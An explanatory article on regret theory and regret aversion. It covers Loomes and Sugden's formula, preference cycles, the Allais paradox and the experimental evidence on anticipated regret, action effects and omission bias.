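# Regret aversion and regret theory: how anticipated regret changes choices

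## Regret theory: how an option is judged against the one given up

Regret theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty. It assumes that people anticipate how they will feel if the option they reject does better than the one they take, and that this feeling influences their choice. The British economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published the theory in 1982 as an alternative to the standard account of rational choice. David Bell of Harvard University independently published much the same idea that year.

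In the 1950s Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in economics for the mathematics of diversification, had to divide his pension contributions between stocks and bonds. He had just published formulas for doing this well, but he did not use them. He told the financial journalist Zweig, in *What Harry Markowitz Meant*, that he had pictured his grief at missing a boom and his grief at being fully invested in a crash, and had split the money in half "to minimize my future regret". Zweig warns against making too much of the story, since Markowitz later moved to a more conventional mix. But it still illustrates regret, because each grief comes from comparing what he would have with what a different choice would have brought him.

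Regret is the painful feeling that one would have done better by choosing differently. Rejoicing is the opposite feeling, that the option one gave up would have turned out worse. Anticipated regret is regret foreseen before choosing. In ordinary use, regret aversion means choosing so as to avoid regret.

Three gambles help to distinguish regret from related ideas. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) used them in an experiment with payoffs in pounds, reported in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*. Each column below represents a state of the world, one of the ways things may turn out, which determines the payoff of every gamble.

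| Option | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (probability 0.3) | State 3 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer bet | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sure sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose someone chooses the long shot over the safer bet and gets nothing because state 2 comes up. The person may feel regret because the safer bet would have paid £8 in that state, and disappointment because the long shot would have paid £18 in state 1. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, likewise distinguish regret, which comes from comparing different options in one state, from disappointment, which comes from comparing one option's outcomes across states. Someone given the long shot without a choice could feel disappointment but would have nothing to regret.

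In machine learning, regret is a measure of performance rather than a feeling. It is the gap between the reward an algorithm collected and the reward that the best strategy in some comparison class would have collected.

Minimax regret, an older rule that the statistician Leonard Savage presented in 1951, also uses gaps of this kind. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Suppose Markowitz had thought that stocks would end up either 20 points ahead of bonds or 20 points behind. Putting everything in either one risks a shortfall of 20 points, while an even split risks only 10, so the rule selects the even split. The rule ignores probabilities, which suits a person who has no estimate of them. It is odd advice for anyone else, because it still selects the even split when stocks have only one chance in a thousand of falling behind. Savage himself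 came to view such methods less favourably, and the later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". Regret theory also compares options within each state, but it weights those comparisons by the probability of each state.

### The formula

The standard account is expected utility: the sum of the utilities of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Every option earns its score alone, and it makes no difference what else was on offer. Regret theory compares two options state by state. A person chooses A over B when

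Σ p × Q[u(A) − u(B)] > 0

Here the sum runs over the states, p is the probability of a state, and u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the outcomes of A and B in that state. Q is the regret function, which turns the utility difference in a state into a weight for the choice.

Loomes and Sugden built Q from simpler parts, starting with what they called "choiceless" utility, u. In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010) explain this as the utility a person would get from an outcome they experienced without choosing it, such as a small bequest from a forgotten relative. If a person's choice gives them x and the other option would have given them y, their total utility is u(x) + R[u(x) − u(y)], where R adds rejoicing when the difference is positive and subtracts regret when it is negative.

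Suppose that in one state A pays x and B pays y, and let d = u(x) − u(y). Choosing A gives u(x) + R(d), and choosing B gives u(y) + R(−d). The difference between these totals is Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of d and of the difference, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). Each state therefore counts as much against B as it does for A, and a state in which both pay the same contributes nothing.

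If Q is linear, the sum splits into the expected utility of A minus the expected utility of B, and regret theory predicts the same choice as expected utility. This can happen even when regret is strong. Suppose each unit of shortfall hurts twice as much as each unit of advantage pleases, so that R(d) is d for gains and 2d for losses. Then Q(d) is 4d, which is still linear, so no choice changes. Laciana and Weber write that the 1982 model departs from expected utility only to the extent that regret far exceeds rejoicing. The formula requires something slightly different, which is that regret and rejoicing, added together, grow faster than the gap that causes them.

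Loomes and Sugden used one such function, R(d) = 1 − 0.8^d, as an illustration. Being 5 units ahead adds 0.67 in rejoicing, while being 5 behind subtracts 2.05 in regret. At 10 units the figures are 0.89 and 8.31, so doubling the gap roughly quadruples the regret.

Formally, regret aversion means that Q is convex (curves upward) for positive differences, with its mirror image for negative ones. One large regret then counts for more than several small ones that add up to it. For example, if Q(d) = d^1.5 for positive d, a single difference of 4 has a weight of 8, while four differences of 1 have a total weight of 4.

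Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explores the possibility that expected utility theory only appears to fail because analysts describe outcomes by money alone. Someone who ends up with £4 after turning down a ticket that won £18 is in a different position from someone who simply has £4. Bell therefore treats regret as a second attribute of an outcome, which people trade off against money much as a house buyer trades off price against distance from work. On this view, people still maximise expected utility when outcomes are described by both money and regret.

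Bell's 1983 sequel, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, argues that people may pay a premium to avoid regret. Apparent risk aversion then combines the declining value of extra money with an aversion to regret. The sequel also covers cases in which the chooser never learns what the rejected option would have paid. The formula above excludes these cases because it assumes that the chooser can compare the two options' outcomes in every state.

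### A preference cycle, worked through

The three gambles show the effect of a convex Q. If u(x) = x^0.8 and Q(d) = d^1.5, functions chosen only for illustration, the utilities of £18, £8, £4 and nothing are 10.10, 5.28, 3.03 and 0.

In state 1 the safer bet is 4.82 behind the long shot. Q turns this into −10.58, and multiplying by the probability of 0.3 gives −3.174. In state 2 the safer bet is 5.28 ahead, which Q turns into 12.13, and multiplying by 0.3 gives +3.638. In state 3 both bets pay nothing. The three states add up to 0.46 in favor of the safer bet. The same steps give the other two comparisons.

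| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet against long shot | −3.174 | +3.638 | 0 | +0.46 |
| Long shot against sure sum | +5.635 | −1.583 | −2.111 | +1.94 |
| Sure sum against safer bet | −1.010 | −1.010 | +2.111 | +0.09 |

So this person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the sure sum, and the sure sum to the safer bet. This preference cycle breaks transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Expected utility with the same u ranks the safer bet first at 3.17, then the sure sum at 3.031 and the long shot at 3.029. The convex Q reverses two of the three pairwise choices. It gives extra weight to the regret of passing up £18 for £4, so the long shot beats the sure sum. It also makes the larger utility gap between nothing and £4 outweigh the more likely but smaller gap between £4 and £8,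 so the sure sum beats the safer bet.

Loomes and colleagues prove that with gambles arranged like these, the cycle can run in only one direction. The three sums in the table add up to 2.49, and regret aversion guarantees that this total is positive. In state 1, the gap between £18 and £4 counts once as a whole and once, with the opposite sign, as two smaller gaps, from 18 to 8 and from 8 to 4. Regret aversion gives the whole gap more weight than the two smaller ones combined. State 2 works the same way with 8, 4 and 0, and in state 3 the weights cancel. A cycle in the opposite direction would need all three sums to be negative, which is impossible because their total is positive whatever the probabilities and utilities. Cycles do occur in experiments, mostly in the predicted direction, though researchers dispute their cause.

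### Preference reversals and the Allais paradox

Cycles of this kind may explain an older puzzle called preference reversal. In experiments that go back to 1971, people put a price on each of two gambles and also choose between them. Many put the higher price on the long shot but choose the safer bet. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, explain how this could come from preferences that are consistent but not transitive.

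The person in the worked example prefers the long shot to £4, so they would sell it only for more than £4. They prefer £4 to the safer bet, so they would accept less than £4 for that one. With the functions used above, their lowest selling prices are £5.06 for the long shot and £3.94 for the safer bet. Yet when choosing between the two gambles, they pick the safer bet. This happens because a person pricing a gamble compares it with a sum of money, and so anticipates different regrets than when comparing it with the other gamble.

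Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, reject this account and attribute the inconsistency to pricing. Because a price is an amount of money, people who have to name one focus too much on the payoffs and overprice gambles with a small chance of a large prize. If overpricing causes the inconsistency, it should disappear when nobody has to name a price, whereas regret should still produce a cycle among plain choices. Loomes and colleagues designed their 1991 experiment, which has no pricing task, to test this.

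Regret theory also accounts for the best-known violation of expected utility theory, which appears in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put to people in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, because both choices depend on whether 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million.

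With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15 for the three prizes, and Q(d) = d^1.5 as before, regret theory favors the certain million in the first choice. The certain million has a 10% chance of falling short by 0.15, which gets a weight of 0.006, while the gamble has a 1% chance of falling short by 1, which gets a weight of 0.010. For the second choice, Laciana and Weber set up the gambles so that they never win in the same state. The larger prize then gets a weight of 0.10 × 1.15^1.5, or 0.123, against 0.110 for the smaller, so the theory favors the larger prize. If the same draw decided both gambles, so that the $5 million ticket could win only when the $1 million ticket did, the second choice would have the same gaps as the first and the explanation would fail. This detail makes no difference in expected utility theory, which uses only each option's own prizes and chances.

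### Is it rational to count regret?

For two options, regret theory is formally close to expected utility theory. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms similar to those Savage used to derive expected utility, dropping transitivity and strengthening some of the others. The philosophical difference is larger, because many theorists regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality.

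Loomes and Sugden start their defence from the fact that people feel regret and rejoicing. These feelings follow from choices, so they are consequences of choosing, just as the money is. A rational person considers the consequences he or she cares about, so counting regret does not seem irrational as long as the person does it consistently. A cycle does not show that the person has been inconsistent. Having the safer bet after turning down the long shot is a different experience from having it after turning down £4, so someone in a cycle is not ranking the same thing both above and below itself. Bell also thought that a theory that includes regret might give better advice as well as better predictions.

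The money-pump objection challenges the conclusion without disputing these premises. Suppose the person in the worked example holds the sure £4. They would pay a penny to swap it for the long shot, another to swap the long shot for the safer bet, and a third to swap the safer bet for £4. They would then hold the £4 again but be three pence poorer, and nothing in their preferences would stop them from repeating the cycle.

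The money-pump objection assumes that preferences between pairs govern every trade, even for someone who can see all three options. Loomes and Sugden (1987) reject that assumption in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. They extend the theory to larger sets of options and show that, under this extension, a person whose pairwise preferences form a cycle neither keeps trading forever nor loses everything to the pump.

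Laciana and Weber's version of the theory illustrates how this can work. They score each option by its expected utility minus a penalty for falling short of the best option in each state. If the penalty is twice the shortfall to the power 1.5, the three gambles still form the same cycle when compared two at a time. With all three on offer, the safer bet scores −7.40, the long shot −8.47 and the sure sum −10.26. Because these scores rank the options in order, a person who sees all three takes the safer bet and stops trading. However, when only the sure sum and the safer bet are on offer, the sure sum scores slightly higher (−1.01 against −1.06), so adding the long shot reverses their order. This will not convince anyone who holds that a third option should never change the ranking of the other two. A person who receives the offers one at a time, without foreseeing the next, can also still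 take small losses, even if protected from bankruptcy.

The economists Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker instead question whether regret deserves weight in a decision just because people feel it. Regret is useful when people learn from it. A driver who regrets skipping a service will book the next one. But when the odds of a lottery are known and chance alone decides the draw, losing does not show that the choice was a mistake, and the same choice would be just as good tomorrow. Regret then teaches nothing and only harms the person who feels it. A rational chooser would do better to get rid of the feeling than to give up money to avoid it.

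Whether it makes sense to pay a little to avoid regret depends largely on whether people can get rid of the feeling. Paying is no stranger than buying an anaesthetic if they can't, but the money is wasted if they could do so with some practice. The objection is also weaker outside gambling, where people have to estimate the odds themselves and a bad result may show that they misjudged them. Loomes and Sugden's defence covers only choosers who bear the consequences. It doesn't cover a doctor who picks the less effective treatment because its failures would be easier to live with, since the patient bears the harm.

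## What experiments show about anticipated regret

Experiments on regret test whether the 1982 formula, with a convex Q, predicts how people choose between gambles, and whether foreseeing regret changes choices at all. The formula could fail even if people often act to avoid regret, because it depends on exact assumptions about how they do so.

### Early support and event splitting

In regret theory, unlike expected utility theory, choices depend on which prizes of the two options occur in the same state. Early tests therefore changed which prizes occurred together while keeping each option's prizes and chances fixed. In an experiment that Loomes published in 1988, such a change raised the average stated value from £17.52 to £22.58. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) reports that about 20% of responses formed cycles in the 1991 experiment with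 the long shot, the safer bet and the sure sum. The predicted cycle was more common than its opposite.

Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, found another explanation for results of the first kind. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, describes one of their tasks, a choice between a 45% chance of 11 and a 55% chance of 7. The table shows two ways of arranging the safer gamble's prize.

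| Option | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer gamble, prizes apart | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Safer gamble, prizes together | 7 | 7 | 0 |

In the first column, the riskier gamble is ahead by the full 11 when the prizes are apart but by only 4 when they are together. A convex Q therefore makes the riskier gamble more attractive when the prizes are apart. With the functions from the worked cycle, its advantage is 2.31 when the prizes are apart and 0.30 when they are together. Under expected utility, its advantage is 0.46 in both cases.

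However, when the prizes are apart, the last two columns are identical, so an experimenter would normally print them as one column with a 55% chance. The 7 then appears once when the prizes are apart and twice when they are together. People tend to give an event more weight when they see it as two smaller events, an effect called event splitting. This makes the safer gamble look better when the prizes are together, which is the same shift regret theory predicts.

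Starmer and Sugden separated regret aversion from event splitting by rearranging the prizes while keeping the columns the same. The effect of the arrangement became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant, but splitting a column changed choices even when the arrangement stayed the same. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that event splitting could explain almost all the earlier evidence for regret aversion. Starmer and Sugden still saw a tendency in the predicted direction and thought it might be clearer in other problems.

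### Measuring the regret function

Bleichrodt and colleagues instead tried to measure Q directly. They gave 55 students in Barcelona choices in which each option paid different amounts in the two states, so that event splitting would not affect the results.

The researchers first looked for amounts of money that were equally far apart in utility. One option paid €20 with probability 1/3 and €16 otherwise, while the other paid an adjustable amount with probability 1/3 and €11 otherwise. They found the adjustable amount that made each student indifferent between the two options, which averaged €34.60. They then replaced the €20 with this amount and repeated the procedure, reaching €47.80 on average, and continued until they had five steps. In every round, the higher amount makes up for the same loss, getting €11 instead of €16, at the same odds. Each step is therefore equally large in utility,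 whatever the shape of Q.

The second task measured how much weight students gave other gaps relative to one of these steps. Suppose one option is better than the other by a single step with probability 3/4 and worse by some larger gap with probability 1/4. A student who is indifferent between the options gives the larger gap three times the weight of a step. If Q were linear, that gap would be three steps wide. On average, it was only 1.7 steps wide in one measurement and 2.0 in another that used different amounts. Weight therefore grew faster than the gap, as regret aversion requires.

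Q was convex for 37 of 42 students and concave for 4 in the first measurement, judging by the area under each student's curve. In the second, it was convex for 41 of 46 and concave for 5. The median exponent in both measurements was about 1.5, which is the value used in the worked cycle.

This is the best evidence for a convex Q, but it has weaknesses. The researchers excluded seven students whose answers to a check question contradicted regret theory. The individual estimates were also noisy. Only 10 students in the first measurement and 19 in the second had a curve whose convexity was statistically significant, and students' exponents in the two measurements were almost uncorrelated (0.02). The results therefore describe the average student but don't show which students are regret averse.

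In a 2007 draft, Bleichrodt and colleagues report a different experiment, with 82 students in Rotterdam and amounts that started at €200 and often passed €1,000. Of the 56 students they analysed, 30 had a convex Q and 12 a concave one. For most of them, though, the curve started out concave. At the median, a gap of two steps had only 1.53 times the weight of one step, and the curve turned convex after that. The 2010 article reports no concave start. The draft's experiment varied probabilities to find Q, while the published one varied amounts of money, which the researchers found less prone to error. The concave start may therefore come from the procedure or the larger sums.

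*Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* (Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng, 2023) reports an online repetition of the measurement with 1,004 participants. Some chose between sums of money and others between medical treatments that offered different numbers of months to live. The averages again seemed to support regret theory, but most individuals violated the predictions of a convex Q, and the results were similar for money and health. The analysis included only 455 people, because many others failed the comprehension questions or gave implausible answers. An earlier repetition with students matched the 2010 results, so the finding may depend on who takes part.

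### Gambles tailored to each person

If Q is convex, it should also predict choices other than those used to measure it. A fixed set of gambles may fail to produce cycles because the amounts are wrong for most people. To avoid this, Baillon and colleagues measured the utility steps of 54 students, then built gambles from each student's own amounts. One of their 14 sets looked like this, with payoffs in steps above the starting amount and each state equally likely.

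| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in each of the other two. The same is true of B compared with C, and of C compared with A. Under expected utility theory, all three are equally good. Anyone with a convex Q should favour the option with the two-step lead, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

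Of the 50 students analysed, 35 had a convex curve. Yet the predicted cycle made up only about 4% of responses, averaged over the 14 sets, and the opposite cycle about 6%. Choosing by coin toss would have produced cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible response patterns are cycles. The researchers also simulated regret-averse people who sometimes make mistakes. They always cycled more than 25% of the time, and about half the time under realistic assumptions, so errors are unlikely to have hidden the effect.

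The results gave slight support to the predicted pattern. Among students whose Q was clearly curved, cycles in each direction became more likely as the curvature increased, but none of these students cycled more than three times in 14 sets. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, predicted the choices better. It scores each option separately, so it does not allow cycles.

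### Rearranging the prizes again

If regret causes the Allais paradox, the paradox should be more common when separate draws decide the two gambles than when both gambles win in the same states. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested this with 296 students in Beijing. They mainly wanted to test salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to the states where payoffs differ most. For these choices, salience theory makes the same prediction as regret theory.

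In one group, the number of columns changed with the arrangement, as in earlier experiments, while the other group always saw five columns. In the second group, separating the draws made the Allais pattern 11 percentage points more common with one set of amounts, hardly changed it with another, and made it 14 points less common with a third, for an average change of about −1 point. In the first group, event splitting added another 34 points on average. The researchers also rearranged pairs of gambles with the same average payoff and variance, and again found no effect in the predicted direction once they controlled for event splitting.

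Tests like this could miss a weak effect of regret, because someone who strongly prefers one gamble's prizes will choose it however the experimenter arranges the states. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) dealt with this by giving both gambles the same prizes. In the example below, each state is equally likely.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
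|---|---|---|---|
| One large lead | 101 | 0 | 53 |
| Two small leads | 0 | 53 | 101 |

Anyone who considers only prizes and chances has no reason to prefer either gamble, so such people should choose each about half the time. A regret-averse person should choose the first, because the 101 more it pays in state 1 matters more to them than the 53 and 48 more the second pays in the other states, combined.

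In an earlier version of the study, Loewenfeld reports that people chose the gamble with one large lead 48.1% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 289 students, 45.1% in an online experiment with 145 people, and 39.0% in another with 158. The laboratory figure is close to chance, but both online figures are clearly below 50%, the opposite of what regret theory predicts.

The preference was strong enough for some people to give up money. In the second online experiment, the researchers made one gamble better by adding a bonus to each of its prizes. People still turned down the better gamble 15% of the time when it had the two small leads, and 27% of the time when it had the single large lead. A minority of participants accounted for most of the pattern. About half paid no attention to the arrangement, 17% consistently favoured the gamble with two small leads, and 21% leaned slightly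 towards it. The rest chose more or less at random, and no group behaved as regret theory predicts.

These results count against regret aversion in the formal sense, but the minority may still have been avoiding regret in the ordinary sense. The gamble with two small leads gives the lower prize in only one state out of three, so it suits someone who wants to make regret less likely and does not much care how large it is. However, part of the effect apparently came from people comparing the numbers printed above and below each other. In another version, the same draw gave both gambles the same prize, so neither choice could turn out worse, but the screen lined up different prizes in each column. People chose the gamble that seemed to have a single large lead only 46% of the time.

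### When people will learn what they gave up

The second question, whether anticipated regret affects choices at all, does not depend on the shape of Q. One way to study it is to vary what people will find out after they choose. Someone who turns down a gamble and never learns its result can wonder about it, but cannot know that it would have paid more.

Bell's 1983 sequel analysed such unresolved alternatives. The sure £4 and the long shot have almost the same expected utility, about 3.03, before regret and rejoicing are included. With Loomes and Sugden's example function, R(d) = 1 − 0.8^d, both values fall. A person who takes the long shot always knows that the alternative was £4, and regret, net of rejoicing, lowers the long shot's value to 2.59. A person who takes the £4 and then sees the draw faces a 30% chance of severe regret, which lowers the value of the £4 to 2.22, so the long shot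 is the better choice.

Suppose instead that a person who takes the £4 never learns the result of the draw and compares the £4 with the long shot's average utility. That person has almost nothing to regret, so the £4 keeps its value of 3.03 and becomes the better choice, even though the prizes and probabilities are the same as before.

In *Consequences of Regret Aversion*, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (1996) tested whether anticipated regret changes choices. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive. They always expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose, and the researchers varied whether they would also learn the result of the other one. Participants became more likely to choose either gamble when they knew they would see its result regardless of their choice.

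Risk aversion cannot explain this, because the gambles did not change and the same motive led some people to take more risk. Curiosity cannot explain it either, because a curious person who is sure to see the riskier gamble's result could choose the safer one and learn both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people act to avoid regret, but it does not show whether Q is convex.

Loewenfeld and Zheng found no effect of immediate feedback in their experiments with same-prize gambles. In the laboratory, people chose the gamble with one large lead 47.8% of the time with immediate feedback and 48.4% without it. Loewenfeld and Zheng showed people the outcome of their own choice either straight away or, for the choice that determined their payment, at the end. Zeelenberg and colleagues instead changed whether people would learn what the rejected gamble had paid, so this result does not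 contradict their earlier finding.

The Dutch postcode lottery creates a similar situation outside the laboratory. A player's ticket number is their postcode, and when a postcode wins, everyone there who bought a ticket gets a prize. People who did not play can therefore find out that they would have won. In the Dutch State Lottery, someone who buys no ticket has no number to check. Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters compared the two lotteries in *Consequences of Regret Aversion in Real Life* (2004) and found that anticipated regret helped predict whether people intended to play the postcode lottery, but not the State Lottery.

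This comparison is more realistic than a laboratory gamble but harder to interpret. The lotteries differ in other ways, and the neighbours also get richer when a postcode wins. Someone may buy a ticket to avoid envy rather than regret, although the two feelings would often occur together.

### Anticipated regret and health behaviour

Health researchers usually ask people about regret directly. They might ask how much someone would regret skipping a vaccination, and then whether that person intends to get it. Noel Brewer, Jessica DeFrank and Melissa Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior*, combined 81 such studies with 45,618 participants. On average, anticipated regret had a correlation of 0.50 with intentions and 0.29 with behaviour. People who expected to regret not acting were more likely to act, while those who expected to regret acting were less likely to.

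These correlations are substantial for this kind of research, and anticipated regret was generally a better predictor than other negative emotions or beliefs about risk. But a correlation of 0.29 means that anticipated regret accounts for only about 8% of the variation in behaviour. It accounts for 25% of the variation in intentions, but that figure may be inflated because people often report their anticipated regret and their intentions in the same questionnaire and try to be consistent.

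Correlations also cannot show that anticipated regret causes the behaviour. A woman's belief that a vaccine is important may explain both her decision to get it and her statement that she would regret skipping it. If so, making her think harder about regret might change nothing. The feedback experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who will learn about the rejected option. However, these experiments involve gambles with known odds, whereas a person deciding about a vaccine may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

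## Acts, omissions and defaults: where regret falls

In the regret formula, regret depends only on the gap between the two options' outcomes, not on whether a person already had the option they ended up with or had to act to get it. In chapter 32 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes cases in which having to act strongly affects how much regret people expect.

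### Kahneman's account

Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known case in 1982. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B, and decides against it. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both then learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B. When asked who feels more regret, 92% of respondents chose George.

Regret theory predicts no difference between the two men, because both hold A, gave up B and missed the same $1,200. But people think a bad outcome causes more regret after an action than after inaction, which researchers call the action effect.

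Another pair of cases suggests that breaking a habit, rather than acting, increases regret. Mr Brown almost never picks up hitchhikers, while Mr Smith often does. Yesterday each of them gave a ride to a man who robbed him. Most people (88%) expect Mr Brown to feel more regret, but only 23% expect others to criticise him more severely than Mr Smith.

Kahneman and Dale Miller explained such results in 1986 with norm theory, according to which a bad outcome hurts more when people can easily imagine a different one, and the normal course of events is the easiest to imagine. Mr Brown can easily picture himself driving past the hitchhiker, as he usually does, and George can easily picture himself leaving his shares alone.

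A default is what happens if no one decides otherwise, or what others expect a person to do. Kahneman writes that the key is whether people depart from the default, not "the difference between commission and omission." Someone who owns shares keeps them by default, so selling them invites regret. When people meet a colleague in the morning, the default is to say hello, and failing to do so invites regret even though it is an omission.

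Kahneman supports this claim with a study of simulated blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. A player can "hit" (take another card) or "stand" (stop). The computer asked some players whether they wished to hit and others whether they wished to stand.

| Question | Answering yes | Answering no |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you wish to hit?" | Takes a card | Stops |
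| "Do you wish to stand?" | Stops | Takes a card |

In both versions, players who had said yes felt much more regret after a bad outcome than those who had said no. If action caused the regret, players would have regretted taking a card more than stopping, whichever question they answered. Kahneman's explanation is that the question suggests a default answer, which is to have no strong wish to do the thing. The study shows that taking a card is not what matters, but action may still matter, since agreeing to a proposal may itself feel more like an action than declining it.

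### Changing the default

If regret follows departures from the default, the action effect should reverse when action is the default. Feldman and Albarracín tested this in *Norm theory and the action-effect* (2016) with four versions of the Paul and George story. In two of them, both men were traders at a firm that valued either action or caution. The table shows how many people expected George, who switched, to feel more regret.

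| What the firm valued | Set by company policy (76 people) | Set by colleagues' behaviour (154 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 88% | 87% |
| Not stated | 72% | 71% |
| Action | 56% | 48% |

In a third experiment, 116 people imagined inheriting $1 million in shares and ending up $200,000 worse off than they could have been, either because they switched or because they didn't. They rated their regret from 0 to 6. In an imaginary society that valued inaction, regret averaged 5.46 for switching and 2.30 for keeping the shares. In a society that valued action, it averaged 4.16 for switching and 4.89 for keeping them.

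Norms clearly weaken the action effect, but there is less evidence that they reverse it. Feldman and Albarracín count the 48% as a reversal, although it is close to the 50% expected by chance. The reversal in the third experiment was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). The descriptions may have been too weak, because 48% of those who read about the firm with a policy of action still thought it would prefer the trader who kept his shares. In the fourth experiment, Paul and George came from the same family and their decisions stayed private. Family norms still shifted the expected regret, so fear of punishment for breaking a norm is unlikely to explain the results.

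A recent failure reverses the effect more convincingly. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues told 165 Dutch students about two football coaches. One brought in three new players, the other kept the same team, and both lost 3–0. When the story did not mention earlier results, about 75% of students thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret, judging by the reported test statistics. When both teams had won their previous match 4–0, the figure was about 91%. When both had lost that match 4–0, it fell to about 33%. After a heavy defeat, people expect a coach to make changes and think he will regret it if he doesn't.

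In the Paul and George story, George both acts and changes an existing course. *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action* (Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub, 2023) separated these by adding stories in which neither person starts with a commitment, such as one where neither owns shares and only one decides to buy some. When action changed an existing course, Iranian participants expected it to cause more regret than inaction, by 0.58 standard deviations. When action started from nothing, the difference was 0.16 and not statistically significant. This supports Kahneman's view that action alone is not enough to increase regret. But not investing is also a default for someone who owns no shares, so the result suggests that an earlier choice creates a much stronger default than not having acted.

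In most of these studies, people compare two characters side by side, which exaggerates the effects. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the hitchhiker study with 342 Americans, and 92% expected the man who broke his habit to feel more regret. *Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined 48 studies of people who broke a routine. The effect was 1.98 standard deviations when participants compared two characters, but 0.60 when each participant read about only one. The smaller figure is a better guide to ordinary life, where people rarely see their own bad luck next to someone else's.

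A situation can also have several defaults, which is a problem for Kahneman's account that more data may not solve. Feldman (2019), in *Normality dimensions and action-effect*, distinguishes a person's past behaviour, the expectations that come with a situation, and social norms. Past behaviour and social norms conflict in the hitchhiker case. Kutscher and Feldman found that 95% of people thought it more common not to pick up hitchhikers, so Mr Smith broke a social norm while Mr Brown broke only his own habit. People expected Mr Brown to feel more regret, but an earlier study of a different case found that social norms mattered more. Kahneman's account can explain either result unless it specifies in advance which default counts.

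### Regret over the long run

The stories above concern regret soon after a bad outcome. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 that people regret actions more in the short term but inaction more in the long run, because the pain of a bad action fades sooner. Kahneman replied that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. The three then studied the question together and reported in *Varieties of regret* (1998) that regrets about actions mainly involve "hot" emotions such as anger. They came to agree that both hot and wistful regret exist.

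The change over time appears in some tests but is probably smaller than it first seemed. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 Americans. FORRT's replication database entry, *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, classes the outcome as mixed. Three studies again showed the pattern, with weaker effects, but the fourth, which asked people about regrets from their own lives, did not. In the original version of that fourth study, 84% had regretted an inaction more over their lifetime, but Silicon Canals notes that this figure came from only 32 people.

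Anticipated regret may therefore push people towards acting or not acting, depending on how far ahead they look. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job may stay if they imagine the first bad month in a new one, but leave if they imagine looking back on the decision at age seventy.

### Omission bias and vaccination

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action, or to prefer risking harm through inaction. The standard example is vaccination, which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron began studying in 1990. Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children, while a vaccine prevents the disease but its side effects kill 5 of every 10,000. Parents who refuse the vaccine because it might kill their child are choosing twice the risk of death. Ritov and Baron found that people took possible harm from a vaccine more seriously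 than possible harm from going without it.

Anticipated regret could explain this, since parents may expect to blame themselves more if the vaccine kills their child than if the disease does. But the health studies that Brewer and colleagues combined suggest that anticipated regret can also favour vaccination, so it does not always produce omission bias. Sepehrinia and colleagues note that, for vaccination and other health decisions, people have tended to expect more regret from not acting. This fits Kahneman's account, since doctors and health authorities have made vaccination the expected choice in many places.

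Researchers disagree about whether vaccination decisions show the bias. Feldman and Albarracín describe a heated debate in which Baron and Ritov report consistent evidence for it, while Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb doubt the findings and argue that the social norm is to vaccinate. Both sides also tried to change what seemed normal, by varying either the standard treatment or what people close to the parent would do, but neither found that this altered the bias. That result is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's account, although strong existing norms about vaccines may have outweighed the brief descriptions in the questionnaires.

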